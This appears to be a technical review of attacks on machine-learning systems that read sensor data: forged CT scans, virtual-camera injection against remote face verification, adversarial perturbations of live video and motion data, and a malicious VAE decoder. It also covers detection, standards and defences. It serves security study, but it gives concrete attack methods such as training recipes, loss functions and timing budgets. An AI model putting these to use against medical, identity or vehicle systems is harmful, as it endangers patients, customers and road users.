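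### What the radiologists and the screening model missed

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 70 edited scans and 30 authentic ones. The first round contained 30 scans with added cancer, 30 with cancer removed, 10 from healthy patients and 10 with real cancer, and the radiologists did not know that any had been edited. Mirsky and colleagues gave the same scans to a deep-learning model that had won a $1 million competition in lung cancer screening.

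The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy. They also agreed that a third of the added cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. They performed well on the authentic scans, so poor diagnostic skill does not explain the errors. Mirsky and colleagues report that the screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been tampered with.

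The paper's detailed counts show a slightly lower success rate for removals. By patient, the radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%). The model missed it in 26 of 30 patients, so by this count it was wrong about 56 of the 60 tampered patients, not all 60. The paper does not explain the difference, but the attack was highly effective by either measure.

Before the second round, the researchers told the radiologists about the attack. The radiologists then read 20 scans, including five with added cancer and five with cancer removed. The attack still succeeded in 9 of 15 readings (60%) for added cancer and 13 of 15 (87%) for removed cancer. Even if every reading were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 36% to 80% for added cancer and 62% to 96% for removed cancer. The warning probably helped with added tumours, but the trial was too small to show whether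 it helped with removed ones.

Suspicion also led the radiologists to label some real findings as fake, and they expressed little confidence in their decisions. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that a doctor who often makes such mistakes may choose not to report an oddity.

The researchers also tested whether an attacker needs a generative network. They wrote a simpler program that pasted real tumours from other patients into healthy scans, and asked one of the radiologists to sort 10 of these from 10 authentic scans. The radiologist identified all 10 fakes but called three of the authentic scans fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had the wrong noise pattern. Mirsky and colleagues contrast this with CT-GAN, which they say succeeds nearly every time. But the radiologist was looking for fakes in this test, so the fair comparison is with the second round, where CT-GAN's added tumours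 succeeded 60% of the time. CT-GAN still did much better, but by a smaller margin than the paper implies.

### Detecting edited scans

If a scanner digitally signed each image at creation, the hospital could detect later changes without examining the anatomy. Without a signature, the hospital has to look for evidence in the image itself, and forensic tools for photographs do not transfer easily to medical scans. Mirsky and colleagues tried one that looks for disturbances in a camera's characteristic noise. It did not work on their scans without adaptation, because reconstructing a CT image changes the noise.

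The small size of an edit can also make it hard to detect. In *Machine Learning Based Medical Image Deepfake Detection*, Solaiyappan and Wen (2021) trained eight kinds of classifier to recognise CT-GAN's edits in two-dimensional slices. On whole slices, the five deep networks reached accuracies of only 43% to 61%, where guessing would give about 50%. Three older methods, including a random forest, reached 95%. Cropping each slice to a square around the edited site raised the deep networks' accuracies to between 63% and 71%. Also adding flipped, shifted and rotated copies of the images raised them to between 95% and 99%.

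These last results depend on knowing where to crop. A hospital could crop around every visible tumour and check whether it is genuine, but it could not do this for a removed tumour, because nothing in the scan shows where it was. Solaiyappan and Wen acknowledge this limit. Their data also contained only 106 edited slices, all from CT-GAN, and rotating slices adds images but not patients.

A detector can search the whole slice piece by piece when the location of the edit is unknown. In *GAN-based Medical Image Small Region Forgery Detection via a Two-Stage Cascade Framework*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2022) note that the edited region may cover less than 1% of a slice, so a detector that examines the whole slice at once mostly processes authentic tissue. They instead trained a network on small sub-images. Their system combines the network's results into a map of suspicious areas, which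 a second classifier uses to decide whether the slice was edited. The map can also show a doctor where to look.

A detector may still learn to recognise one generator's edits and miss another's. *M3Dsynth* (2023) addresses this with more than 8,000 edited lung scans from three generators. One uses the same family of methods as CT-GAN, one is a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two types of image, and one is a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues rejected CycleGAN because it could not add realistic tumours to their scans. Its inclusion four years later suggests that a detector trained only on CT-GAN could quickly become outdated.

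A detector that is highly accurate in the laboratory could still raise too many false alarms for routine use. Doctors in the United States carried out about 79 million CT scans in 2016. At that volume, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of authentic scans would raise about 790,000 false alarms a year, almost certainly far more than the number of real attacks. Such a detector may be more useful for investigating a suspicious scan than for checking every scan.

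### Software that poses as a camera

In a remote identity check, a customer typically photographs an identity document and then their own face. Software compares the two faces, and a liveness check looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. Trying to fool the check by holding up a photograph or wearing a mask is called a presentation attack. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of CLR Labs told industry members that the best liveness checks easily recognise a screen held up to the camera. This gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

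An attacker can replace the video in a camera stream by using a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a physical camera. Many people use one for ordinary purposes, such as changing the background in a video call. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two ways to misuse it. In the simpler one, the program delivers a synthetic video in place of the camera's picture. In the other, a real camera films the attacker, and software replaces the attacker's face with the victim's in real time before the virtual camera passes the video on. The false face moves with the attacker's, so the attacker can follow an instruction to turn or nod.

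In a remote face check, the attacker usually owns the phone or computer and so controls the data path from the start, unlike the car thief and the hospital intruder, who had to break into someone else's system. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) notes that encryption does little to protect the service, because the false video enters before the encrypted connection begins. It also finds that the attack is much easier on a personal computer, where virtual cameras are simple to set up, than on a phone, where attackers have used special hardware, modified software or interference with the network.

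The same work divides the injected material into deepfakes, replayed recordings and adversarial examples. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require that a face matcher accept the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 comparisons, but this limit does not protect against a replayed recording, because the recording shows the victim's own face.

### Rules and tests for identity checks

NIST's SP 800-63-4 guidelines set US requirements for organisations that verify identities. NIST says liveness checks make injection harder, since the forged video has to pass them too, but considers them insufficient on their own.

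NIST requires three measures for remote checks that use images or video. The organisation must use technical controls that increase confidence in the camera, for example by detecting virtual cameras, software that imitates a phone, or phones with their built-in restrictions removed. It must also analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery and use authenticated, protected channels. If a staff member conducts the check by video, the organisation must also include unpredictable requests, such as asking the person to move an object between the camera and their face.

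NIST's guidelines recommend authenticating the camera or attesting the device, but do not require either. This leaves a gap, because software that looks for a virtual camera runs on a device that the attacker may control and alter. A remote system must accept fewer than 7% of presentation attacks in a standard test. For forged media, the organisation must test its analysis software and document how often it misses forgeries, but the guidelines set no maximum.

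*Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), the European standards committee's specification for testing these defences, defines an injection attack as replacing a person's biometric sample after capture but before the system extracts features from it. It separates the attack method, such as a virtual camera, from the attack instrument, such as a deepfake video. This distinction is useful to defenders because a check for virtual cameras could catch an injected video however realistic it is. A deepfake detector might catch a forgery that arrived by an unknown route, but it would not be expected to flag a genuine recording that had been injected.

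Testers rate an attack by the time, skill, equipment and knowledge of the product it requires, and by how easily the attacker can obtain the product and the victim's biometric data. The specification also covers how a product treats legitimate users, since a system that rejected everyone would stop every attack. It does not cover evaluating cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips, so a good result does not show how well a product authenticates its camera.

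SIS published a Swedish edition, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in February 2026. In June, the US laboratory iBeta began testing products against the European specification (Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, 2026). The international counterpart, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, was still a working draft that month, with publication planned for 2027. A separate ISO project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, was at an earlier stage.

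### How common and how successful injection is

Good public data on how often biometric injection attacks occur is hard to find. ISO's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection*, the proposal for the international standard, refers to "several examples in the news and in the literature" and to serious effects on identity fraud. This supports the claim that real attacks occur, but it isn't enough to estimate their frequency.

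The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives injection its own section in *Remote ID Proofing Good Practices* (2024). According to PYMNTS, a trade publication, people the agency surveyed named injection and deepfake presentation attacks as the two hardest biometric attacks to counter. Their answers are informed opinion from people in the field and do not measure how often either attack succeeds.

Commercial sources offer more precise numbers based on weaker evidence. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* repeats a forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028 from a market report aimed at buyers of detection products. A count of attempts would not show how many succeeded.

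iProov, which sells face verification, claims in *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* that its product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing while rejecting 1.3% of legitimate users. The value of this result depends on how many attempts the testers made and how varied they were. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 1% after 300 attempts. That limit applies only to the kinds of attack tested, and a new virtual camera or face-swapping program could succeed more often.

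## Small perturbations applied to a live stream

An intermediary can add a small perturbation to every frame while leaving the scene recognisable, rather than change what the picture shows by inserting signs or swapping faces. At 30 frames a second, it has only 33 milliseconds to alter each frame.

If the tampering takes longer than that, frames pile up or the intermediary has to drop some. Several processors working in parallel could maintain the frame rate, but each frame would still arrive late. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, used small robot cars that had to go from image capture to motor movement within 100 milliseconds to steer stably. An extra 33 milliseconds would use up a third of that time.

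### What each method costs per frame

The single-step formula given earlier comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one forward pass through the model to compute the error and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The paper attributes its success to neural networks behaving too much like linear functions. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights w₁ to wₙ, then moving every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by

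ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large change in the classifier's output. One network in the paper misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

FGSM is fast, but it does not find the smallest change that would work, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) gets closer by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each:

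xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y))).

Here J is again the model's error, α is the step size, and Π brings the result back within the budget ε whenever a step exceeds it. Computing time grows with the number of steps. If one forward and backward pass took 5 milliseconds, FGSM would meet the deadline easily, but ten steps of PGD would take 50 milliseconds and miss it. Consecutive video frames look alike, however, so an attacker can start from the previous frame's perturbation and take only one more step.

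With a universal perturbation, the attacker does nearly all the work before the attack. The attacker collects sample images and searches for a single pattern δ that maximizes the model's average error on x + δ, with no value of δ larger than ε. During the attack, the intermediary only adds the stored pattern to each frame. The patterns that Sadi and colleagues computed changed the label for most ImageNet pictures. However, the pattern is the same in every frame, which gives a defender something constant to look for.

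Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a network to produce a different perturbation for each input. Their method, advGAN, uses the same kind of paired training as CT-GAN, but the generator G outputs a perturbation G(x) to add to the picture, not a piece of new tissue. Training minimises

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge,

where α and β are now weights that set the balance between the terms. L_adv is low when the victim model gives x + G(x) the attacker's chosen label. L_GAN is low when the discriminator cannot distinguish altered pictures from originals. L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), so it stays at zero until the perturbation grows larger than a chosen size c. On handwritten digits, the full objective succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator.

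| Method | Work during the attack | What the attacker must have during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One forward and one backward pass | The model's parameters, or a shadow model |
| PGD with k steps | k forward and backward passes | The same |
| Universal perturbation | One addition per pixel value | The stored pattern |
| advGAN | One pass through the generator | The trained generator |

An intermediary on a cable can use a stored pattern or a generator without any connection to the victim model, but somebody must first have prepared it against that model or a good imitation. Xiao and colleagues tested two ways of building the imitation. When they used only the victim's answers to ordinary pictures, advGAN succeeded against two classifiers of small colour images in 10.3% and 13.3% of attempts. When they also submitted altered pictures during training and kept updating the imitation,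 advGAN succeeded in 78.5% and 81.8%. An intermediary who never sees how the victim responds to altered data cannot use the second method.

### Measured speeds

Xiao and colleagues report that perturbing 1,000 small images takes 0.06 seconds with FGSM, less than 0.01 seconds with advGAN and more than three hours with an optimisation method. *AI-GAN* (2020) lists the same times for FGSM and advGAN and adds 0.7 seconds for PGD. If the PGD time is also for 1,000 images, even PGD takes less than a millisecond per image.

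These times are a poor guide to a live attack. The images were tiny, and graphics cards are most efficient when they process many images at once, whereas a camera delivers one frame at a time. The comparisons are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues measured advGAN as 10 to 30 times slower than their own malicious decoder and FGSM as about 10,000 times slower, which would make FGSM several hundred times slower than advGAN. In Xiao and colleagues' test, FGSM could be as little as six times slower than advGAN. This discrepancy probably comes more from the software and how the researchers ran it than from the methods themselves.

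*PAR-AdvGAN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more useful figure for full-sized pictures. Its generator works in several rounds and receives both the original image and its own latest version each time, which keeps the perturbation from growing too large. It processed up to 335.5 images a second at 299 by 299 pixels, or about 3 milliseconds each. That is a tenth of the time available, but the generator ran on a powerful workstation graphics card that an attacker could not hide inside a camera cable.

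### Adding a fixed pattern on a USB cable

The hardware described earlier, which sits between a USB camera and an object detector, avoids this problem by using a universal perturbation. A small board such as a Raspberry Pi reads the camera's raw images, adds the perturbation, and appears to the host as an ordinary camera. The attacker does not need to break into the host's operating system, but does need the detector's parameters beforehand to compute the perturbation.

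One attack aimed to make a detector, a version of YOLO, report many objects that were not there. The attack's pattern was computed from 30 seconds of simulated driving on one map, then tested on that map and six others. After the pattern had been trained for 100 rounds, the detector reported an average of 346 objects per image on the original map and between 25 and 100 on the others. The pattern still worked in unfamiliar streets and weather, but much less strongly.

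The designers also tried computing a fresh perturbation for each frame on a desktop graphics card. This ran at 12.44 frames per second, which was fast enough for their 10-frame-per-second video but less than half the speed a 30-frame-per-second camera requires.

To add even a stored pattern to the current frame, the device must hold that frame briefly. The attacker whom Peri and Wool assume on a car's network cannot hold a frame, and would have to get its own packets in before the genuine ones for the whole frame.

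### Tests on small self-driving cars

Nguyen and colleagues measured what happens when an attacker computes perturbations on the vehicle itself. They used two research platforms, a Waveshare JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, and took their main measurements on the Yahboom, which has the faster processor. Its camera recorded 30 frames a second. A ResNet-18 neural network received the lower half of each frame and predicted a point on the road for the car to steer towards. The network produced coordinates rather than a class label, but the attacks work the same way.

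Each run consisted of five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. The researchers carried out 10 runs for each attack. They defined steering deviation as the absolute difference between the steering value under attack and the average value in normal driving.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Increase in processing time | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
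| FGSM | 0.272 | 23.8% | 21.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.419 | 3,360% | 68.5% |
| Random noise added to the camera stream | 0.196 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Camera frame replaced with a synthetic road picture | 0.342 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Steering output replaced after the model | 0.723 | 2.1% | 0.3% |

PGD overwhelmed the onboard processor even though the researchers applied it to only every third frame. The lost frames do not by themselves explain the bad steering, because when the researchers simply discarded frames, the frame rate fell by 74.8% but the deviation was only 0.083.

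The perturbations were large. The researchers set the budget, ε, to 1 on the network's internal scale, or about 57 of the 255 brightness levels, far above Kurakin and colleagues' limit of 16. The PGD settings were also unusual. Each run started from a random point within the budget and took 10 steps of 0.01, so the gradient could move a value by at most 0.1, a tenth of the budget. Much of the change was probably random noise, and the experiment may be a poor guide to what well-tuned PGD would do.

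Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who has already broken in, knows the model completely, and can change data anywhere in the car's software. Their results therefore describe the damage after a break-in, not how hard it would be to break in. They measured steering commands, not whether a car left its lane, and tested no defences.

Timing can expose an attack that runs on the victim's own processor. A monitor would easily detect PGD's 34-fold increase in processing time, but it would be much less likely to detect the replaced frame by timing alone. An intermediary with separate hardware would add no load to the car's processor.

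### Motion sensors allow more time

Motion-sensor data arrive far more slowly than video. Many activity-recognition models classify a window of readings together, and a window of 128 readings at 50 a second lasts 2.56 seconds. An intermediary who alters whole windows before sending them to a cloud service has time to run a perturbation generator even on modest hardware.

Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, built such a generator for accelerometer and gyroscope data. It takes a window x and outputs a perturbation δ, which the attacker adds before the data leave for the cloud. Training minimises

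L = L_B + λ‖δ‖²,

where L_B is low when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label, and λ sets how heavily to penalise large changes. The researchers call δ a "backdoor trigger", but nobody has tampered with the classifier, so it is an adversarial perturbation in the sense used here.

The attack succeeded in 91% of cases against a system that recognises people by their walk, and in 98% and 97% against two systems that recognise activities such as sitting or climbing stairs. Random changes more than twice as large on average succeeded in only 7%, 20% and 67% of cases respectively. The generator's changes averaged between 12% and 26% of the original readings, which is not negligible, though it might be hard to see in a plot of a jerky signal.

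These results depend on the attacker's access to data and to the classifier. The generator trained on 70% of the classifier's own training data. When the researchers gave it separate data amounting to 10% of the whole collection, success fell to 54% against the walking-recognition system but stayed at 95% or more against the activity models. The description "black-box" is also doubtful, because training adjusts the generator using gradients of L_B, which depends on the classifier's output. Calculating those gradients normally requires the classifier's parameters, so an attacker who could see only its labels would probably need a shadow model or another way to estimate them.

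### Why make a small change at all?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. A small perturbation budget seems to fail this test when the attacker is an intermediary, because someone who can replace the whole input has no obvious reason to limit each pixel to a tiny change.

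The car experiments support this objection. A synthetic road picture disturbed the steering more than FGSM did, and it required no gradients or knowledge of the model. Changing the steering command directly had an even larger average effect, although the results varied widely between runs.

*CITADEL* (2026) provides similar evidence from a system that detects radio jamming in industrial networks. Its sensors measure how radio signals change on the way to the receiver, and a gateway passes these measurements to a second-stage model. An attacker who controlled the gateway evaded that model in 93.7% of cases by replaying old measurements, but in at most 13.5% with random perturbations. The paper concludes that the model resists digital tampering other than replay, but random perturbations are too weak a test to support this. Chathoth and Lee's comparison shows how much better a trained generator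 can do with smaller changes. The replay result does show that an intermediary may be able to evade a classifier with old data and no machine learning.

A small change is useful to an attacker when people also see the data. Suppose a guard watches a factory's video feed while a classifier checks it for faulty parts. If an intermediary replaces the image of a cracked part with that of a sound one, the guard may notice that the video no longer matches the conveyor belt. If the intermediary perturbs the image slightly instead, the guard still sees the crack but the classifier misses it. The same applies to a scan that a doctor reads and a model also screens, and to stored video that investigators may watch after an accident. A perturbed frame also keeps the real movement, shadows and clock display, which a forger would have to imitate.

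This reply works only if the observer receives the data after the intermediary has changed it. If the guard's screen has its own connection to the camera, the intermediary can send the classifier anything without the guard seeing it. But an automatic comparison of the two feeds could expose even a tiny perturbation.

The observer also determines how large the change can be without being noticed. A person glancing at a small screen may miss alterations well above 16 brightness levels, while a program trained to find adversarial noise may detect much smaller ones. Laboratory studies use a fixed value of ε as a convenient substitute for these observers, but a real intermediary doesn't have to stay within that limit.

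### What robust training offers

Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand perturbations by including them in its training. The developer looks for model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y)].

The inner part finds the most harmful perturbation within the budget, usually with PGD, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce the resulting error. With 10 steps of PGD, each round of training needs about 11 forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. The extra computation falls mainly on the developer because the finished model runs at its normal speed, which suits a camera with a 33-millisecond deadline.

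Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This depends on the attack, so a measured value is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the strongest possible attack. For example, Xiao and colleagues attacked a publicly released robust model for handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 92.76% when they worked from a shadow model and 88.93% when they trained the generator against the model itself. Both figures date from 2018, and classifying small grey digits is much easier than recognising objects on a road.

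Training against one attacker's perturbations may also fail when the attacker adapts. Chathoth and Lee retrained their walking-recognition classifier on altered data from their generator, and it then classified 94.12% of such data correctly. But when they trained a new generator against the improved classifier, the attack succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 91% originally, so the retraining had in effect protected against only the first generator. Training against a new worst case at every step, as the formula above requires, should generalise better, but they did not test it.

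### Guarantees within a budget

Certified robustness replaces the test against known attacks with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing is a common method. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most frequent label. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ and that the winning label has a probability of at least p, where p is greater than one half. Then no perturbation with a straight-line size below

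R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In practice, the system estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated high confidence.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, so an intermediary can exceed R by changing a single pixel. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image by 8 brightness levels out of 255, which few people would notice, gives a distance of about 12.2. Beyond R, the label may stay the same, but the guarantee no longer rules out a change.

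The guarantee assumes that the received frame lies within R of the original, but nothing on the data path enforces this limit. To check it, the receiver would need the original frame, which it could then classify instead. If an attacker replaces the frame, the guarantee applies to the replacement rather than the original.

Smoothing has to meet the same deadline as the attack. If a system classified 100 noisy copies of each frame one after another, it would have a third of a millisecond per copy. Nguyen and colleagues left such defences out of their experiments partly because heavy ones exceed their cars' computing and time limits.

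Robust models remain useful against an intermediary who has to stay unnoticed, because they can force that attacker to make larger changes, which a person or a separate detector is more likely to notice. If no person or detector checks the data, the attacker can just make the larger changes.

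## A decoder trained to output adversarial examples

Before a sensor's data reach the classifier, some systems compress them for transmission and rebuild them on arrival, or run them through a neural network that removes noise. The classifier then receives only that network's output. An attacker who controls the network can train it to rebuild images in a form that the classifier mislabels, with no separate step to add a perturbation. Wang and colleagues built their attack this way, using a variational autoencoder (VAE), and called the result a malicious variational decoder.

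### How a VAE works

A VAE consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an input x to a short list of numbers z, the latent code, and the decoder approximately rebuilds x from z. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection had 784 pixel values and a code of 10 numbers. A small colour photograph from the CIFAR10 collection had 3,072 pixel values and a code of 128 numbers.

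The encoder does not output the code directly. For each position j in the code, it outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and the VAE draws zⱼ at random from the normal distribution that they describe. Training minimises

L = reconstruction error + Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²).

The reconstruction error is small when the decoder's output resembles x. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distributions are from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A position with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one with μ = 1 and σ = 1 adds 0.5.

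These two goals conflict. If the divergence fell to zero for every input, all pictures would have the same distribution of codes, and a code would contain no information about which picture to rebuild. Training therefore balances the two goals, and the rebuilt pictures usually look somewhat blurred.

### Training the malicious decoder

The attacker prepares the decoder in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary VAE on images similar to the victim's.
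2. If the decoder has to work with an encoder whose parameters are unknown, feed images to that encoder, record the code for each, and train the decoder to turn these codes back into the images. The researchers call this calibration.
3. Freeze the encoder, so that further training changes only the decoder.
4. Retrain the decoder to mislead the classifier while keeping its output close to the original image.

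In the last step, the decoder g learns to minimise

c · L_adv + ‖g(e(x)) − x‖₂,

where e is the encoder and the constant c sets the balance between the two goals. The adversarial loss, L_adv, is

L_adv = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ − Z_t, −κ).

Here Zᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i, t is the label the attacker wants, and κ sets how far the score for t should exceed the scores for the other classes.

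Suppose a factory classifier has three classes, "sound", "cracked" and "scratched", and the attacker wants it to label a cracked part as sound. The scores might change as follows during training.

| Stage of training | Sound (target) | Cracked | Scratched | Best other score minus target | L_adv, κ = 0 | L_adv, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Partway | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
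| Label has changed | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Later | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | −2.4 | 0 | −2.0 |

With κ = 0, the adversarial loss stops falling as soon as "sound" has the highest score. After that, only the distance term has any effect, and it pulls the image back towards the original until the image is barely misclassified. With κ = 2, training keeps widening the lead of "sound" until it reaches 2, which makes the wrong label more secure. The main comparisons used κ = 0. Raising κ to as much as 40 made the attack work slightly more often against unknown classifiers without moving the images further from the originals.

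Training the decoder requires gradients from the victim model or a shadow model. Once trained, the decoder needs only one pass to attack each image. Each decoder has one fixed target class, so Wang and colleagues trained ten to cover the ten classes in each collection.

The reported values of c, 0.01 for MNIST and 0.003 for CIFAR10, do not fit the printed formula. With weights that small, an adversarial loss of 3 would add at most 0.03 to the total, while the distance term averaged between 4 and 5. Training would have given almost no weight to misleading the classifier. The researchers' software probably scaled the distance differently, for example by averaging it over the pixels, so anyone who repeats the experiment from the formula alone might get a different result.

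### Two ways to use the decoder

If a system has no VAE, an attacker can insert one between the input and the classifier. Because the attacker supplies the encoder, they always know its parameters and don't need to calibrate. The drawback is that the VAE blurs images that were previously sharp.

Alternatively, an attacker can replace the decoder in a system that already uses a VAE, for instance to remove noise or to compress readings from a wireless sensor network. The genuine encoder still works as usual. Users of such a system already expect some blur, so the adversarial pictures may attract less attention.

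Wang and colleagues define four settings by what the attacker knows. In all of them, the attacker has suitable training images and knows how many numbers the code contains. The table gives the average success rate for targeted attacks, with the rates for the worst and best of the ten target classes in brackets.

| Setting | Classifier's parameters | Encoder's parameters | Success on MNIST | Success on CIFAR10 |
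|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-white-box | Known | Known | 97.6% (96.1–99.2%) | 99.6% (99.0–100%) |
| Black-box-encoder | Known | Unknown | 97.9% (95.7–99.3%) | 99.7% (98.7–100%) |
| Black-box-classifier | Unknown | Known | 38.2% (17.8–61.5%) | 58.6% (31.1–90.0%) |
| Double-black-box | Unknown | Unknown | 37.6% (15.7–56.4%) | 58.1% (24.8–90.0%) |

The attacker's success depended heavily on knowing the classifier but hardly at all on knowing the encoder. The paper's abstract reports success rates above 95%, but targeted attacks reached that level only when the attacker knew the classifier.

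The adversarial examples may have transferred better on CIFAR10 because the shadow classifier was more similar to the victim there. It had the same convolutional layers and differed only in its final section, which was larger. On MNIST, the shadow classifier had twice as many convolutional layers as the victim.

The "unknown" encoders were also very similar to the attacker's own, differing on both collections only in the size of one layer (512 units against 600 or 1,024). The experiments did not test how well calibration works with an encoder of a different design.

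### A rule that the attack breaks

The double-black-box setting is supposed to be the strictest. Its definition forbids the attacker from querying the victim's encoder to learn about the codes, but the calibration step uses such queries. Wang and colleagues justify them by treating the attacker as an insider. The success rates of 37.6% and 58.1% therefore apply to an attacker who can run images through the encoder and read the codes.

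The queries are probably essential. The researchers argue that a decoder should depend little on which encoder it works with, because training pushes every VAE's codes towards the same normal distribution. But two encoders can produce the same distribution and still assign different codes to the same picture. For example, if the first and second numbers in every code had the same distribution, swapping them would not change the overall statistics, but a decoder trained on the original order would rebuild the wrong pictures. Calibration solves this by using matched pairs of images and codes.

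Calibrating the decoder may not require much data. The researchers repeated the calibration with between 10% and 100% of their data. The amount had no significant effect on MNIST, but on CIFAR10 more data reduced the distortion.

### Speed and distortion

The researchers compared the decoder with FGSM, advGAN and the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. All four attacked a known classifier. The distances below are straight-line distances from the original image.

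| Method | Time per MNIST image | Time per CIFAR10 image | Mean distance, MNIST | Mean distance, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious decoder (encoder unknown) | 0.2 ms | 0.35 ms | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| advGAN | 1.85 ms | 10.5 ms | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| FGSM | 1,880 ms | 1,970 ms | 7.5 | 16.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 77,500 ms | 57,600 ms | 0.9 | 0.16 |

The attack is reported to be 10,000 times faster than methods that optimise each image, but this claim depends on FGSM times that are hard to believe. The victim classifiers had only four and eight layers with trainable weights, so a graphics card should finish FGSM's single gradient step in a few milliseconds. The measured times probably included setting up the software for each image. If FGSM really took 5 milliseconds, the decoder would be about 14 to 25 times faster. The Carlini–Wagner times are more plausible because that method repeats its calculation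 many times.

The decoder would be useful to an intermediary even if the larger claim were wrong. If it took 3.5 milliseconds instead of 0.35, it could still process a small image well within the 33 milliseconds between video frames. A decoder for full-sized pictures would need far more computation, and the researchers did not build one.

The decoder is fast, but it distorts images heavily. On CIFAR10, its images were 30 times further from the originals than the Carlini–Wagner method's. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the decoder's distance of 4.8 is equivalent to changing every value by about 22 of 255 brightness levels, and the Carlini–Wagner distance to less than one level. Wang and colleagues describe their distortion as comparable with advGAN's, although on CIFAR10 it was 2.6 times as large.

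The comparison with FGSM is also inconsistent with the paper's stated budget. The paper lists a budget of 0.1 for CIFAR10, which limits the distance over an image's 3,072 values to 0.1 · √3072, or about 5.5. The largest distance it reports is 16.627, almost exactly what a budget of 0.3 would give. At the stated budget, FGSM would have distorted the images about as much as the decoder did.

Some of the decoder's distortion is ordinary blur that a harmless VAE would also cause. The researchers acknowledge that their CIFAR10 images are blurred and suggest using a better type of VAE. Comparing a replaced decoder's output with the genuine decoder's output would be more informative, since the classifier normally receives the latter.

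The choice of test images also limits the results. For each dataset, the tests used 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly both before and after a harmless VAE rebuilt them. This sensibly avoided counting errors caused by blur as successful attacks, but it excluded images that a VAE reproduces badly. An attacker who added a VAE to a working system would have to process those too, and the extra random errors might prompt someone to investigate.

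There is strong evidence that an attacker who knows a small classifier can train a decoder to mislead it. The evidence is much weaker for an attacker who does not know the classifier, and there is none for images the size of a camera frame.

### Defences that the researchers discuss

Wang and colleagues suggested defences for each use of the decoder but did not test them. If someone has secretly added a VAE, the system could apply random changes to each image before classifying it, which might disrupt the adversarial pattern. An attacker who expected this could train the decoder to succeed on average over many such changes, as earlier researchers did for individual adversarial examples.

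The developer could also train the classifier to resist perturbations. The researchers expect this to help against attackers who do not know the model, but less against those who do.

If the system already contains a VAE, it is often impossible to detect tampering by comparing the classifier's labels for the image before encoding and after decoding. When a sensor compresses its data before sending them, the receiver never has the original. The discussion leaves out a more direct remedy for a replaced decoder, which is to verify that the installed decoder is the one the developer supplied.

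### Denoisers with a hidden trigger

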